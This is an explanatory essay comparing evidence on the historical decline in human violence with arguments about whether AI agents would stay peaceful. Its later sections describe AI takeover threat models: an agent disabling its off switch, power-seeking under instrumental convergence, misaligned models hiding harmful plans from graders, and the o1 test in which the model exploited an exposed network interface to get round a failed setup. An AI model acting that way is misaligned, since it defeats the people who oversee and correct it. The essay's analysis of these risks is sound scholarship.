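# Which causes of the decline in human violence would apply to AI

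## How far human violence has fallen, and the causes proposed

Violence, the use of force to harm, destroy or seize, kills a smaller share of people today than in most earlier societies for which figures exist. A villager in fourteenth-century Europe was far more likely to be killed by a neighbour than a European is now, and states have given up once-ordinary practices such as judicial torture and chattel slavery. Scholars disagree about when the decline began, how steep it was, what caused it, and above all whether it extends to war. In the best-known account, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined over the long run. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take comfort from that record. Whether they should depends on what caused the decline and whether the same causes would act on machines.

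Violence is usually measured in violent deaths per 100,000 people per year. At a constant rate of 100, someone who would otherwise live to sixty has about a one in seventeen chance of dying violently first.

### Societies without states

Nobody counted deaths in prehistory, so estimates of how many were violent come from marks of injury on skeletons or from anthropologists' records of how people died in stateless societies that survived into recent times. Both kinds of evidence are sparse, and the choice of sites and peoples to include can change the estimate by a factor of four.

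In *Better Angels*, Pinker reported that at least 14 per cent of prehistoric hunter-gatherers died violently. John Halstead and Phil Thomson, whose 2022 re-analysis is summarised in the magazine Works in Progress, convert this to at least 420 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year and object to the sample behind it. Pinker's source had only 21 archaeological sites, and his data mixed hunter-gatherers with farmers who lived without a state. The data also included recent peoples such as the Ache of Paraguay, and attributed 30 per cent of Ache deaths to warfare. Loggers with guns did most of that killing, so the Ache are a poor guide to life before farming. Halstead and Thomson gathered about 150 hunter-gatherer sites. In their ethnographic data, they kept only nomadic peoples who had no chiefs and had not lived for long in contact with farmers or states. They estimated about 100 violent deaths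 per 100,000 people a year.

Rutar (2024), in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war*, reached a similar number by a different method. He began with 29 non-state societies of every kind, which averaged 488. The average fell to 378 when he added ten foraging peoples from a second sample and removed infanticides and suicides from two of the records. It fell to 122 when he kept only nomadic foragers, who probably most resemble humans of the deep past. Skeletal evidence is consistent with this. Of almost 13,000 hunter-gatherer skeletons from the early Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, 1.7 per cent show signs of a violent death, compared with 5.2 per cent of almost 12,000 farmers' skeletons from the same period. Halstead and Thomson's correction for badly preserved bones and for wounds that leave no mark on bone raises both figures but leaves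 the ratio at roughly one to three.

Violence therefore seems to have risen when foragers settled, farmed and formed hierarchies, and then fallen under states. Rutar draws this conclusion, and the anthropologist Douglas Fry had outlined the same pattern a decade earlier.

The evidence for the left side of the hill is limited. The oldest undisputed evidence of warfare is a graveyard at Jebel Sahaba, in the Nile valley, about 13,700 years old. Only 154 of the 13,732 skeletons in Halstead and Thomson's data are older than that, so there is almost no data for nearly all of the species' existence. Recent foragers also differ widely: the Hadza of Tanzania had a rate of 6.6 and the Murngin of Australia one of 330. The historian Azar Gat holds that Aboriginal Australia, a whole continent of foragers without farming neighbours, was quite warlike, which Fry disputes. Other anthropologists doubt that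 small nomadic bands were as typical of prehistory as the argument requires.

In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) called Halstead and Thomson's re-analysis the likely standard reference and replied that his own contrast had been between societies with and without states, not between hunter-gatherers and everyone else. He pointed out that, on their numbers, every category of stateless society still has a higher rate of violent death than the twentieth century, at 75 per 100,000 people a year, and a far higher rate than the twenty-first, at 8. This is correct, but the margins differ. Early farmers, at 277, died violently almost four times as often as people in the twentieth century. For people before agriculture, at 103, the ratio is only about 1.4, and the evidence is so sparse that the difference could easily disappear. The best-supported claim is that stateless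 farming societies were very violent and that modern states are much less so.

### Homicide within states

The evidence improves from the late Middle Ages because coroners and towns recorded killings. The criminologist Manuel Eisner pooled many of these local counts into the long series that most accounts of European homicide now use. Pinker (2013), in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, puts the fall between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century at thirty-five-fold or more. Rutar reports a twentieth-century European rate of one or two, which implies a medieval rate of at least 35. Rutar also averages the records of Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Switzerland and France for 1425 to 1825 and finds a rate of about 13.

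Police and health statistics provide recent homicide rates. *Fifty two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour*, a release from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, gives 2021 rates of 2.2 per 100,000 people in Europe and 5.8 worldwide. A United Nations passage reproduced on the website Human Progress puts the world rate at 5.9 in 2015 and 5.1 in 2024.

| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year | What the figure counts |
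|---|---|---|
| People before agriculture | 103 | All violence, from skeletons (Rutar) |
| Recent nomadic foragers | 122 | All violence, from ethnography (Rutar) |
| Early farmers | 277 | All violence, from skeletons (Rutar) |
| Non-state societies of all kinds | 378 to 488 | All violence, from ethnography (Rutar) |
| World, twentieth century | 75 | All violence (Pinker) |
| World, 2004–21 | 8 | All violence (Works in Progress) |
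| Six European countries, 1425–1825 | 13 | Homicide only (Rutar) |
| Europe, 2021 | 2.2 | Homicide only (UNODC) |
| World, 2024 | 5.1 | Homicide only (Human Progress) |

Pinker argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* that the fall in murder is not just the result of better medicine, though a stabbing that killed a man in 1400 might put him in hospital for a week today. Much of the decline came before the late nineteenth century, at a time when doctors killed about as many patients as they saved. He adds that robbery and rape, whose counts do not depend on medical care, have risen and fallen together with murder in recent decades.

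The decline has had reversals and has not reached everywhere. Crime rose in the 1960s and fell in the 1990s. In 2021 the Americas had a homicide rate of 15 per 100,000 people, slightly above Rutar's average for early modern Europe. Still, few serious scholars dispute the European fall, and there is a statistical reason for confidence in it. Fifty-two homicides an hour make about 455,000 a year, nearly all of them separate events with one or a few victims, so no single murder can shift the total. Most of the argument about war arises because a single war can shift a total that large.

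### War since 1945

No two great powers have fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Western European countries, which by Pinker's count had started about two new wars a year for six hundred years, have started none against each other since 1945. Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace". Pinker also tracks the worldwide death rate from interstate and civil war combined, which was almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, in the low teens around the time of Vietnam, in single digits in the 1970s and 1980s, and below 1 in the early twenty-first century. His figures for the years since 1946 come from researchers in Uppsala and Oslo who record individual armed conflicts. For larger wars back to 1816, he uses the Correlates of War database.

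Rutar uses a catalogue of conflicts since 1400, smoothed over fifteen years at a time, and finds no lasting fall in the death rate from one century to the next before 1950. The rate averages 18.8 but ranges from about 1 in quiet periods to 164 in the first half of the seventeenth century and 175 in the first half of the twentieth.

Recent years have also been violent. PRIO's *Conflict trends*, a 2026 survey from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, counts 65 active conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946. Eight of them were between states, twice as many as the year before, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). These included conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. NPR, citing the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, puts the year's deaths from all organised violence at about 244,600, the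 most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. PRIO, using data from the same programme, gives more than 255,000. Massacres of civilians, most of them in Sudan, account for much of the increase. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, more than five times the previous year's number.

The 244,600 deaths in 2025 come to about 3 per 100,000 people, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. The rate for wars involving a state, which excludes one-sided violence and fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels, is a little under 2. Rutar's fifteen-year averages for 2000 to 2022 range from 0.31 to 1.05. That 2025 rate is about six times the lowest of these averages, but still less than a hundredth of the level of the Second World War.

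### Whether the long peace is a trend

In the mid-twentieth century, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that new wars start at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. The probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, where α is about 1.5 for large wars. When α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average death toll of the wars observed so far never converges, and the next war can change it drastically.

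In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude that giants had died out.

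Clauset then tested whether the long peace could be a run of this kind. He took the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset and counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which the chance that a war would be large never changed, by keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace. A burst like the ten large wars between 1914 and 1939 appeared in about 11 per cent.

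Next he ran the simulation forward to find how long the post-war pattern must last before chance becomes an implausible explanation by the usual 95 per cent standard. It would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003, or only a few decades less if no large war at all had followed 2003. Under the same unchanging model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is 43 per cent.

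This result is weak evidence against a decline because the test has little power. Large wars were half as frequent after 1940 as before, yet the test cannot distinguish that drop from chance. A real decline of moderate size could therefore give the same result. Clauset acknowledges that his results rule out only a dramatic change in whatever generates wars.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from a much longer record, 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. By unadjusted death tolls, conflicts that kill at least five million have come about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differ from that average by more than a century. Sixty or seventy years without one is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. They also estimate that the true average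 toll of a conflict is roughly two to three times the average in the historical sample, because the sample is unlikely to contain the worst that could happen. They are scornful of Pinker, but conclude only that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, goes further and compares the long peace to a marksman firing at a barn and then painting the target around the holes.

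The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made the most sustained case of this sort in a 2019 book. As Rutar recounts it, Braumoeller accepts that the long peace happened but denies that it marks a systematic shift. Great powers also kept the peace from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. Both periods ended abruptly, and he expects this one to end too. Other statisticians have since tested his claim and sided with Pinker, but Rutar judges that there is no firm consensus.

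Several of the studies that do find a change ask a slightly different question. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) built a procedure to search for breaks anywhere in a series, without fixing a date in advance. They checked that it could find breaks they had planted in simulated power-law data, then ran it on two databases of battle deaths. It found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and others near the 1830s and 1994. That supports a real change after the Second World War. But a break in 1950 that follows another in 1910 may mean only that an exceptionally bloody forty years ended and the world returned to something like its nineteenth-century pattern of war. On this reading, the finding is compatible with Clauset's.

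Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little sign of a decline in raw battle deaths since 1816, but a clear one after 1945 once the deaths are divided by world population. Pinker defends dividing by population because what matters to a person is the chance of dying by violence. If the number of victims holds steady while the population doubles, he argues, something must have kept all the extra people safe. Clauset objects that this assumes each additional person adds equally to the world's wars, as though doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen worse. Since the world's population has grown so much in two centuries, the adjustment produces a decline almost automatically. Pinker's rate is the right one for judging how dangerous life is for an average person, but Clauset's count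 is better for judging how likely states are to start an enormous war.

Pinker gives two replies to the charge that the world has simply been lucky. The first is that the world may have just come out of a spell of very bad luck, since three men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were responsible for most of the twentieth century's deaths from war and genocide. This is fair, but he seems to overlook that if chance explains the terrible decades, it may also explain the quiet ones that followed. His second reply is stronger. He claims only that large wars have been absent and that their absence needs explaining, and he does not predict that they will never return.

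Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, tracked yearly battle deaths within wars fought between 1946 and 2008. Deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and falls of the same size were about as common. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states did not, and they remained at risk of escalating. The rising number of interstate conflicts therefore matters more than one would judge from their present death toll.

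The fall in homicide within states is among the best-established findings in the history of violence, at least for Europe. War deaths per person have also fallen since 1945, despite a rise in recent years. It is not known whether the underlying chance of a very large war has dropped, and Clauset estimates that it will not be known for most of this century.

### The causes proposed

In the 1930s, the German sociologist Norbert Elias attributed the decline in violence to what he called the civilising process. As royal courts and markets made people depend on a growing number of others, people learned to think ahead and restrain their impulses. This process changes individuals, but it requires a consolidating state to start it.

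Pinker proposes several historical causes. A state with a monopoly on force, meaning that it reserves the legitimate use of violence to itself, removes the gain from attacking a neighbour. This affects individuals and groups such as clans and gangs. Trade makes other people worth more alive than dead, and affects both individuals and states. He also points to the growing influence of women, to the literacy and travel that widened people's sympathies, and to habits of reasoning that led people to treat violence as a problem to solve. These last causes affect individual minds, and influence how states behave only through the people who govern or vote.

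The historian Ian Morris argues in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that war itself started the decline in violence. In his account, conquerors built ever larger societies, whose rulers then suppressed killing among the subjects they taxed. War thus acts first on groups, by merging them into states, and individuals become safer afterwards.

Mutual vulnerability restrains people who know that a victim, or the victim's relatives, can hit back hard. It can operate at any level, from two foragers with poisoned arrows to two nuclear powers, though Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons explain the long peace. Longer lives are another possible cause, one that acts on individuals. Someone who expects to live fifty more years has more to lose in a knife fight than someone who expects to live ten.

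Some explanations apply only to relations between states. Democracies almost never fight one another. This pattern has withstood many attempts to explain it away, though nobody has settled why it holds. Realist political scientists instead credit the distribution of power, which was first split between two superpowers and then concentrated in one. Rutar objects that the long spells of peace in the nineteenth century came when there were several great powers. International organisations may also help, but the evidence is mixed.

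These proposed causes are compatible with each other, and we cannot separate their effects using the historical record alone, because strong states, commerce, schooling and long lives spread over much the same centuries and often in the same places. To learn what each contributes, we have to examine how it works and its enabling conditions, which are the circumstances it needs to have its effect, such as a court's need to be able to catch thieves in order to restrain them.

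An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people it affects. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. Violence by such systems would include both physical attacks and attacks carried out through computers. The question is which of the enabling conditions that helped to pacify humans would be present between AI agents and humans, and which would be present among AI agents.

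## The argument from human history to AI, and the motives it assumes

In 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten civilisation, the inventor Ray Kurzweil responded in Time. He offered several reassurances, including the decline in violence that Pinker had documented three years earlier. Kurzweil expected a billion or more people to have AI, rather than one or two groups. He foresaw conflicts "among groups of people, each enhanced by AI", so his argument did not address an AI that fights for its own ends.

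This is the easiest version of the argument to defend, because the fighters would be the same people whom courts, trade and schooling already restrain. But part of it rests on Kurzweil's doubtful claim that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries. By Rutar's figures, the rate in even the quietest fifteen years since 2000 was still about one-sixtieth of the long-run average.

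Ian Morris discussed the harder case, violence between humans and powerful AI, in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast. Morris doubted that machines would compete with humans for much. He thought they would not want food, and perhaps not land. They would want energy, but a superintelligence could surely find sources so large that human consumption would hardly matter. He also expected the gap in power between machines and humans to grow so wide that violence would "shrivel and shrivel". He acknowledged that the history of competition between species, taken alone, suggests humans will disappear quite soon, because about 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct and he thinks most of them lost out to competitors. He warned several times that he might be too optimistic.

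Wiblin described himself as fairly optimistic too, but he argued the opposite case. For most of history, the way to get rich was to raise an armed force and take a share of what farmers grew. Rulers can still live by force where wealth comes from natural resources such as oil, because they need to hold the oil fields but can neglect the population. He argued that humans would be in the same position as that population once machines do all the productive work. He also noted that the United States is fairly peaceful today, but its founders drove earlier inhabitants off the land. A machine civilisation could likewise become peaceful after dispossessing humanity.

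Morris's argument about power explains only why the weaker side holds back. Citizens refrain from attacking the state because they would lose, and humans might well leave a superintelligence alone for the same reason. In Morris's account of how states formed, rulers spared the people they conquered because they wanted living taxpayers, but he gives no equivalent reason for a machine to spare humans.

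Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, argued in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a superintelligence with no concern for humans would take even the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that workers trade with billionaires, and that some countries with almost no army are not invaded. The usual explanation is that war costs more than trade, so people compromise even when one side is much stronger. Barnett argued that AI agents would start out in a world that already had law and property, and that unlike animals they could talk to humans and sign contracts, so they could get rich within the system. He did not claim that humans would like the result or stay in charge forever.

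A critic replied that modern peace is a special case. By his recollection, only 8 per cent of the past 3,500 years were free of war. He argued that the present calm depends on international law and on an economy in which skilled labour is expensive and raw materials are fairly cheap. Advanced AI would reverse those prices, he argued, because anyone with enough hardware could have as much labour as they liked, and resources would become the bottleneck. Barnett answered that even in a year with a war somewhere, most people got what they wanted by other means. He saw no reason why law should disappear. He added that if machinery became the expensive input, war might become less attractive, since the enemy could bomb the factories. Before accepting the objection, he wanted a more precise theory of why the world is peaceful now and how those causes would change.

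That is a fair request, but Barnett needs the same theory. Unless he knows why people keep the peace, he cannot infer that AI agents would too. Another commenter raised a similar difficulty. If AI agents got rich peacefully, they would soon produce everything, while humans lived on taxes and investments. The agents would then all gain by switching together to a system that left humans out. Barnett's view assumes that very capable agents could not organise this switch.

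### The premises and how to test them

Spelled out, the argument from human history runs roughly as follows.

1. Violence among humans has fallen a long way.
2. Particular causes brought it down, and not luck.
3. Those causes need certain enabling conditions, which would also be present where AI agents are involved.
4. AI agents would have no stronger motives for violence than people have.
5. So violence that involves AI agents should also be rare.

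Most of the disagreement about AI is about enabling conditions and motives, and people who find the decline in human violence reassuring seldom state their assumptions about either.

"Where AI agents are involved" covers how AI agents treat humans, how they treat one another, and how humans treat them. A cause of peace may work in one of these relations and fail in another. For example, people who depend on the work of AI agents have a reason not to destroy them, but agents that don't need human work lack that reason to spare people.

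Morris could easily picture machines turning to violence only if they expected humans to attack the equipment they run on. How humans treat AI agents may therefore affect how safe humans are. Good relations among the agents could also make humans less safe, because agents that trust each other are better able to act together against a third party.

The test for each proposed cause is whether its enabling conditions would hold in each of the three relations. Morris gives the example of students who sometimes tell him that he is wrong about everything. He doesn't settle the matter by hitting them with a rock, because he would lose far more than he gained. That is true only because the police could work out who did it, a prison could hold him, and he would hate being there. These conditions might not hold for an AI agent. If it ran as many copies in several countries, it might be hard to identify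 and impossible to lock up, and it might not mind confinement at all.

### Whether AI agents would have human motives

Restraints on violence matter only if there are motives for violence. In *Better Angels*, Pinker describes five sources of violence, which differ in what triggers them and in how the brain produces them. He rejects the popular idea that people have a single urge to violence that builds up until they have to release it. Instrumental violence is force used as a means to an end, as when a robber stabs a man for his wallet. Dominance is the desire for authority, prestige and glory, whether among people in a bar or among nations. Revenge is the urge to punish a wrong, and sadism is pleasure in another's suffering. Ideology is a shared set of beliefs, usually about a perfect future, that seems to justify any amount of killing.

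Pinker treats human nature as fixed and argues that changed circumstances brought out its more peaceful side. He also considers whether humans have recently evolved to be less violent, but his explanation of the decline does not depend on it. The historical causes he lists therefore worked on creatures with those five motives and with empathy, self-control, a moral sense and reason, which can counteract them. The same circumstances might affect an agent with other motives quite differently.

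Pinker has since argued that AI systems need not have the worst human motives. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he accuses people who fear an AI takeover of confusing intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Humans want to dominate rivals and accumulate resources because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers can build an intelligent machine without giving it those desires.

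This argument is persuasive for dominance, revenge and sadism, and removing those motives would remove a lot of violence. Morris says that most researchers who study human violence agree that resources are not its main cause. Men kill mostly over reputation, and especially over sexual rivalry. An AI agent has no mates to compete for and may have no pride to wound. But today's language models learn from human writing, much of which is about grudges and rivalry, so they may pick up the behaviour without the biology behind it. An agent might also retaliate against every attack because it had worked out that this deters attackers, and so behave like a vengeful person without feeling vengeful.

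Pinker has a weaker answer on instrumental violence, which by his own definition requires only a goal and an obstacle, not a will to power. Ideology is also a problem for his argument. He argues that ideologues are so dangerous because they pursue an unlimited good and so can justify unlimited harm. An AI agent with a single goal and no sense of when to stop would reason in much the same way. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

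Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting. He says they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but cannot understand a request. He argues that the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret what a speaker means *is* intelligence. But this conflicts with his main point, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that is true, an AI that understands what people meant may still not want to do it. He also relied on the weakness of AI at the time, which he said could do little outside the problems it was set up to solve, but that description is no longer accurate.

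### Reasons to seek power whatever the goal

Pinker agrees with the people he criticises more than he acknowledges. His claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. Pinker infers that nobody should expect a clever machine to want power, while Bostrom infers that nobody should expect it to care about people either, and gives a reason why it might still seek power.

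That reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all goal-directed systems will protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and try to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would raise their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

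An agent whose only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it neither fears death nor enjoys control. Suppose it succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it stays on, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81 per cent, which rises to 90 per cent if it disables the switch. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about pawns but fights for every one because that is how it wins.

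The coffee example works only because the agent cares about nothing else and because disabling the switch has no downside for it. Thorstad's objection concerns the first assumption. He divides Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals, which he accepts, and the claim that many agents would therefore pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not imply that AI systems will be catastrophically hard to shut down, unless one adds strong premises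 that nobody has yet properly defended.

The usual explanation for why AI agents would disempower humans is that they will be misaligned, but Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned and harmless. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. Thorstad looks at the standard examples of training gone wrong and finds no misalignment that severe. One agent, rewarded for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He says these were simple systems, and that language models understand morality far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cancer cure,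 it refused and gave sensible reasons.

Thorstad is right that usefulness alone does not lead to catastrophe. His test of GPT-4o is weaker evidence than he suggests, because giving the right answer in conversation shows only that a model knows it. The test doesn't show how the model would act when the wrong choice would help with its task. His remark that most people find world domination unappealing is also open to question. Yudkowsky points out that most people have never been offered the world, so their lack of interest is weak evidence of what they would do with a real chance. If scruples are what keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, then the safety of AI agents depends on whether developers can give them similarly strong scruples. The argument from history was attractive partly because it seemed not to depend on developers doing so.

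In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent's values are drawn at random, with no bias toward any outcome, and that it always picks the option with the highest expected value according to those values. Under his definitions, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. When one option gives strictly more power than another, such an agent is usually more likely to choose it, and under some of the definitions it is at least as likely to, so Omohundro and Bostrom were right to that extent.

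Often, however, neither option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter and leaves each of the others with a one-in-twelve chance. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers A, because B leaves a one-in-twelve risk of it. An agent that cares only about getting one outcome prefers B, because A gives it just a one-in-nine chance. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, which we do not know.

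The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better than that, whatever the agent's goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts little about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where nobody can hope for total control and seeking it is risky. It predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining such control, unless the agent expects to do well without power or would lose a lot by seeking it.

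The causes of peace among humans mostly work by making an attack harmful to the attacker or unlikely to succeed. An agent close to total control would be the hardest to restrain in this way, and on Tarsney's analysis it would also have the strongest general reason to attack. Tarsney adds that his argument does not show that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random, since developers train them and may succeed in making them averse to power. One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense, though it tends to when they want different things and neither will defer.

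An agent may have a reason to take something, but not a strong enough one. Barnett gives the example of Costa Rica, which has no army. The United States could easily occupy it but doesn't want to, because it would lose more than it gained, even if the losses were small. Similarly, even if an AI could kill humans with little loss to itself, it would still have to gain more than it lost. Barnett counts human resistance, the breach of existing laws and norms, and distrust from other AI agents among the losses. One reply was that sufficiently advanced technology would reduce the losses to about zero, while a little extra energy early on might let an AI reach star systems that would otherwise drift out of range as the universe expands. Barnett accepts that if the losses really were zero, any gain would be enough. Both sides are comparing gains and losses that may be tiny, and neither has a way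 to measure them.

### Selection against aggression

Developers might breed the dangerous motives out of AI systems, and there may be a human precedent. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned and usually timed so that the attacker is likely to win at little risk. Humans are unusually low in reactive aggression. By Wrangham's account, chimpanzees attack members of their own community at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies do. But humans are very good at proactive aggression, including ambushes, executions and wars.

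Wrangham argues that humans domesticated themselves. Once our ancestors had language, weaker men could agree in private to kill a bully who was too strong for any one of them. Over perhaps 300,000 years, these killings removed men with violent tempers, and calmer men left more descendants. As evidence, he points out that human faces became smaller and the sexes more alike, changes that also separate many domesticated animals from their wild ancestors. Critics doubt that domesticated species share a single set of traits, and shifts in diet or climate might account for some of the changes in human bones. The process is also far too slow to explain why homicide fell after the Middle Ages. At most, it explains how people became calm enough for courts and markets to influence them.

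If Wrangham is right, planned aggression survived for two reasons. The executioners used it themselves, so selection could hardly remove it, and a careful plotter was harder to catch than a man who lost his temper openly. The second reason also applies to AI. Developers train a model by rewarding some of its behaviour and penalising the rest, but they can penalise only what they or their automated graders notice. They can easily notice threats, insults and clumsy rule-breaking, but may miss a harmful plan that an agent conceals until it has a good opportunity. Even Thorstad, who has doubts about catastrophe, accepts that misaligned agents may have incentives to deceive the people who check them.

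In other respects, AI developers are better placed than Wrangham's executioners. They can test the same model in thousands of staged situations that tempt it to misbehave, examine its internal workings to some extent, and retrain it within weeks. They also don't need the model to commit planned violence to keep order, whereas the executioners relied on their own planned violence. The comparison gives a reason to expect AI systems to be well-mannered, but much less reason to expect that they would never plan an attack.

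Companies also have to sell what they train, and opinions differ about what the market rewards. Yudkowsky argues that it rewards persistence. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. As evidence, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems, and Yudkowsky argues that such training naturally teaches a model to look for another way when the first one fails.

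A commenter replied that training produces only as much persistence as the objective rewards. AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to win at Go by any margin, often plays carelessly once it is sure to win and finishes half a point ahead. He added that businesses would rather buy an agent that explains why a task cannot be done than one that does it by alarming means. Both sides seem partly right. The o1 incident harmed nobody, and it shows a model that does not give up easily, which is different from a model that attacks people. But customers mostly punish the failures that hurt them. A company whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. If the agent instead wins contracts by secretly sabotaging a competitor's systems, the company will profit and may never find out why.

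## Shared vulnerability

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in their vulnerability to one another. One man may be far stronger than another, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

Hobbes treated this equality as a cause of war, even though it gives everyone a reason to be careful. When two people of similar ability want the same thing, each can hope to get it. Each also knows that the other could kill him, so the safest course may be to attack first. Hobbes wanted a state because he thought only a common power over both people could remove this danger.

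In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that small foraging bands are egalitarian because their members work to restrain those who would like to dominate. When a man starts giving orders, the others mock him. If he carries on, they ignore or shun him, and as a last resort they kill him. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, for example, a man called /Twi had killed three people. The community ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him repeatedly with poisoned arrows.

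Wrangham thinks such killings slowly changed human nature, but the threat of being killed also restrains anyone who understands it. The threat works because a few ordinary men with poisoned arrows can kill even the strongest man, and he has to live among them and has only one life.

Nuclear deterrence is a similar restraint between states. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other's cities even after a surprise attack, and they never went to war with each other. It is unclear how much the weapons contributed to this. They did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. India and Pakistan fought a small war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. Defenders of deterrence can reply that these attackers had limited aims, so a nuclear response was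 never very likely. The main evidence for deterrence is then the absence of a war between great powers, and Clauset's simulations suggest that a period that long without one could easily be due to chance.

### The temptation to strike first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The guns make a fight very dangerous for both, but also more likely, because whoever fires first will probably survive.

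If each man were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by shooting first. This is one reason both superpowers put missiles on submarines, where an enemy could not find and destroy them all at once. On this theory, deterrence is most stable when each side's people are vulnerable to attack but its weapons are not. If a state fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes of an attack, a false alarm may be enough to start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He guessed correctly that the system was faulty.

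Shared vulnerability keeps the peace only if each side can hurt something the other values, can still do so after being attacked, and can work out who attacked it.

### Why rivals usually settle

The losses rivals would suffer by fighting also give them something to bargain with. The political scientist James Fearon explained this in 1995 with what scholars now call the bargaining model of war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the model to AI.

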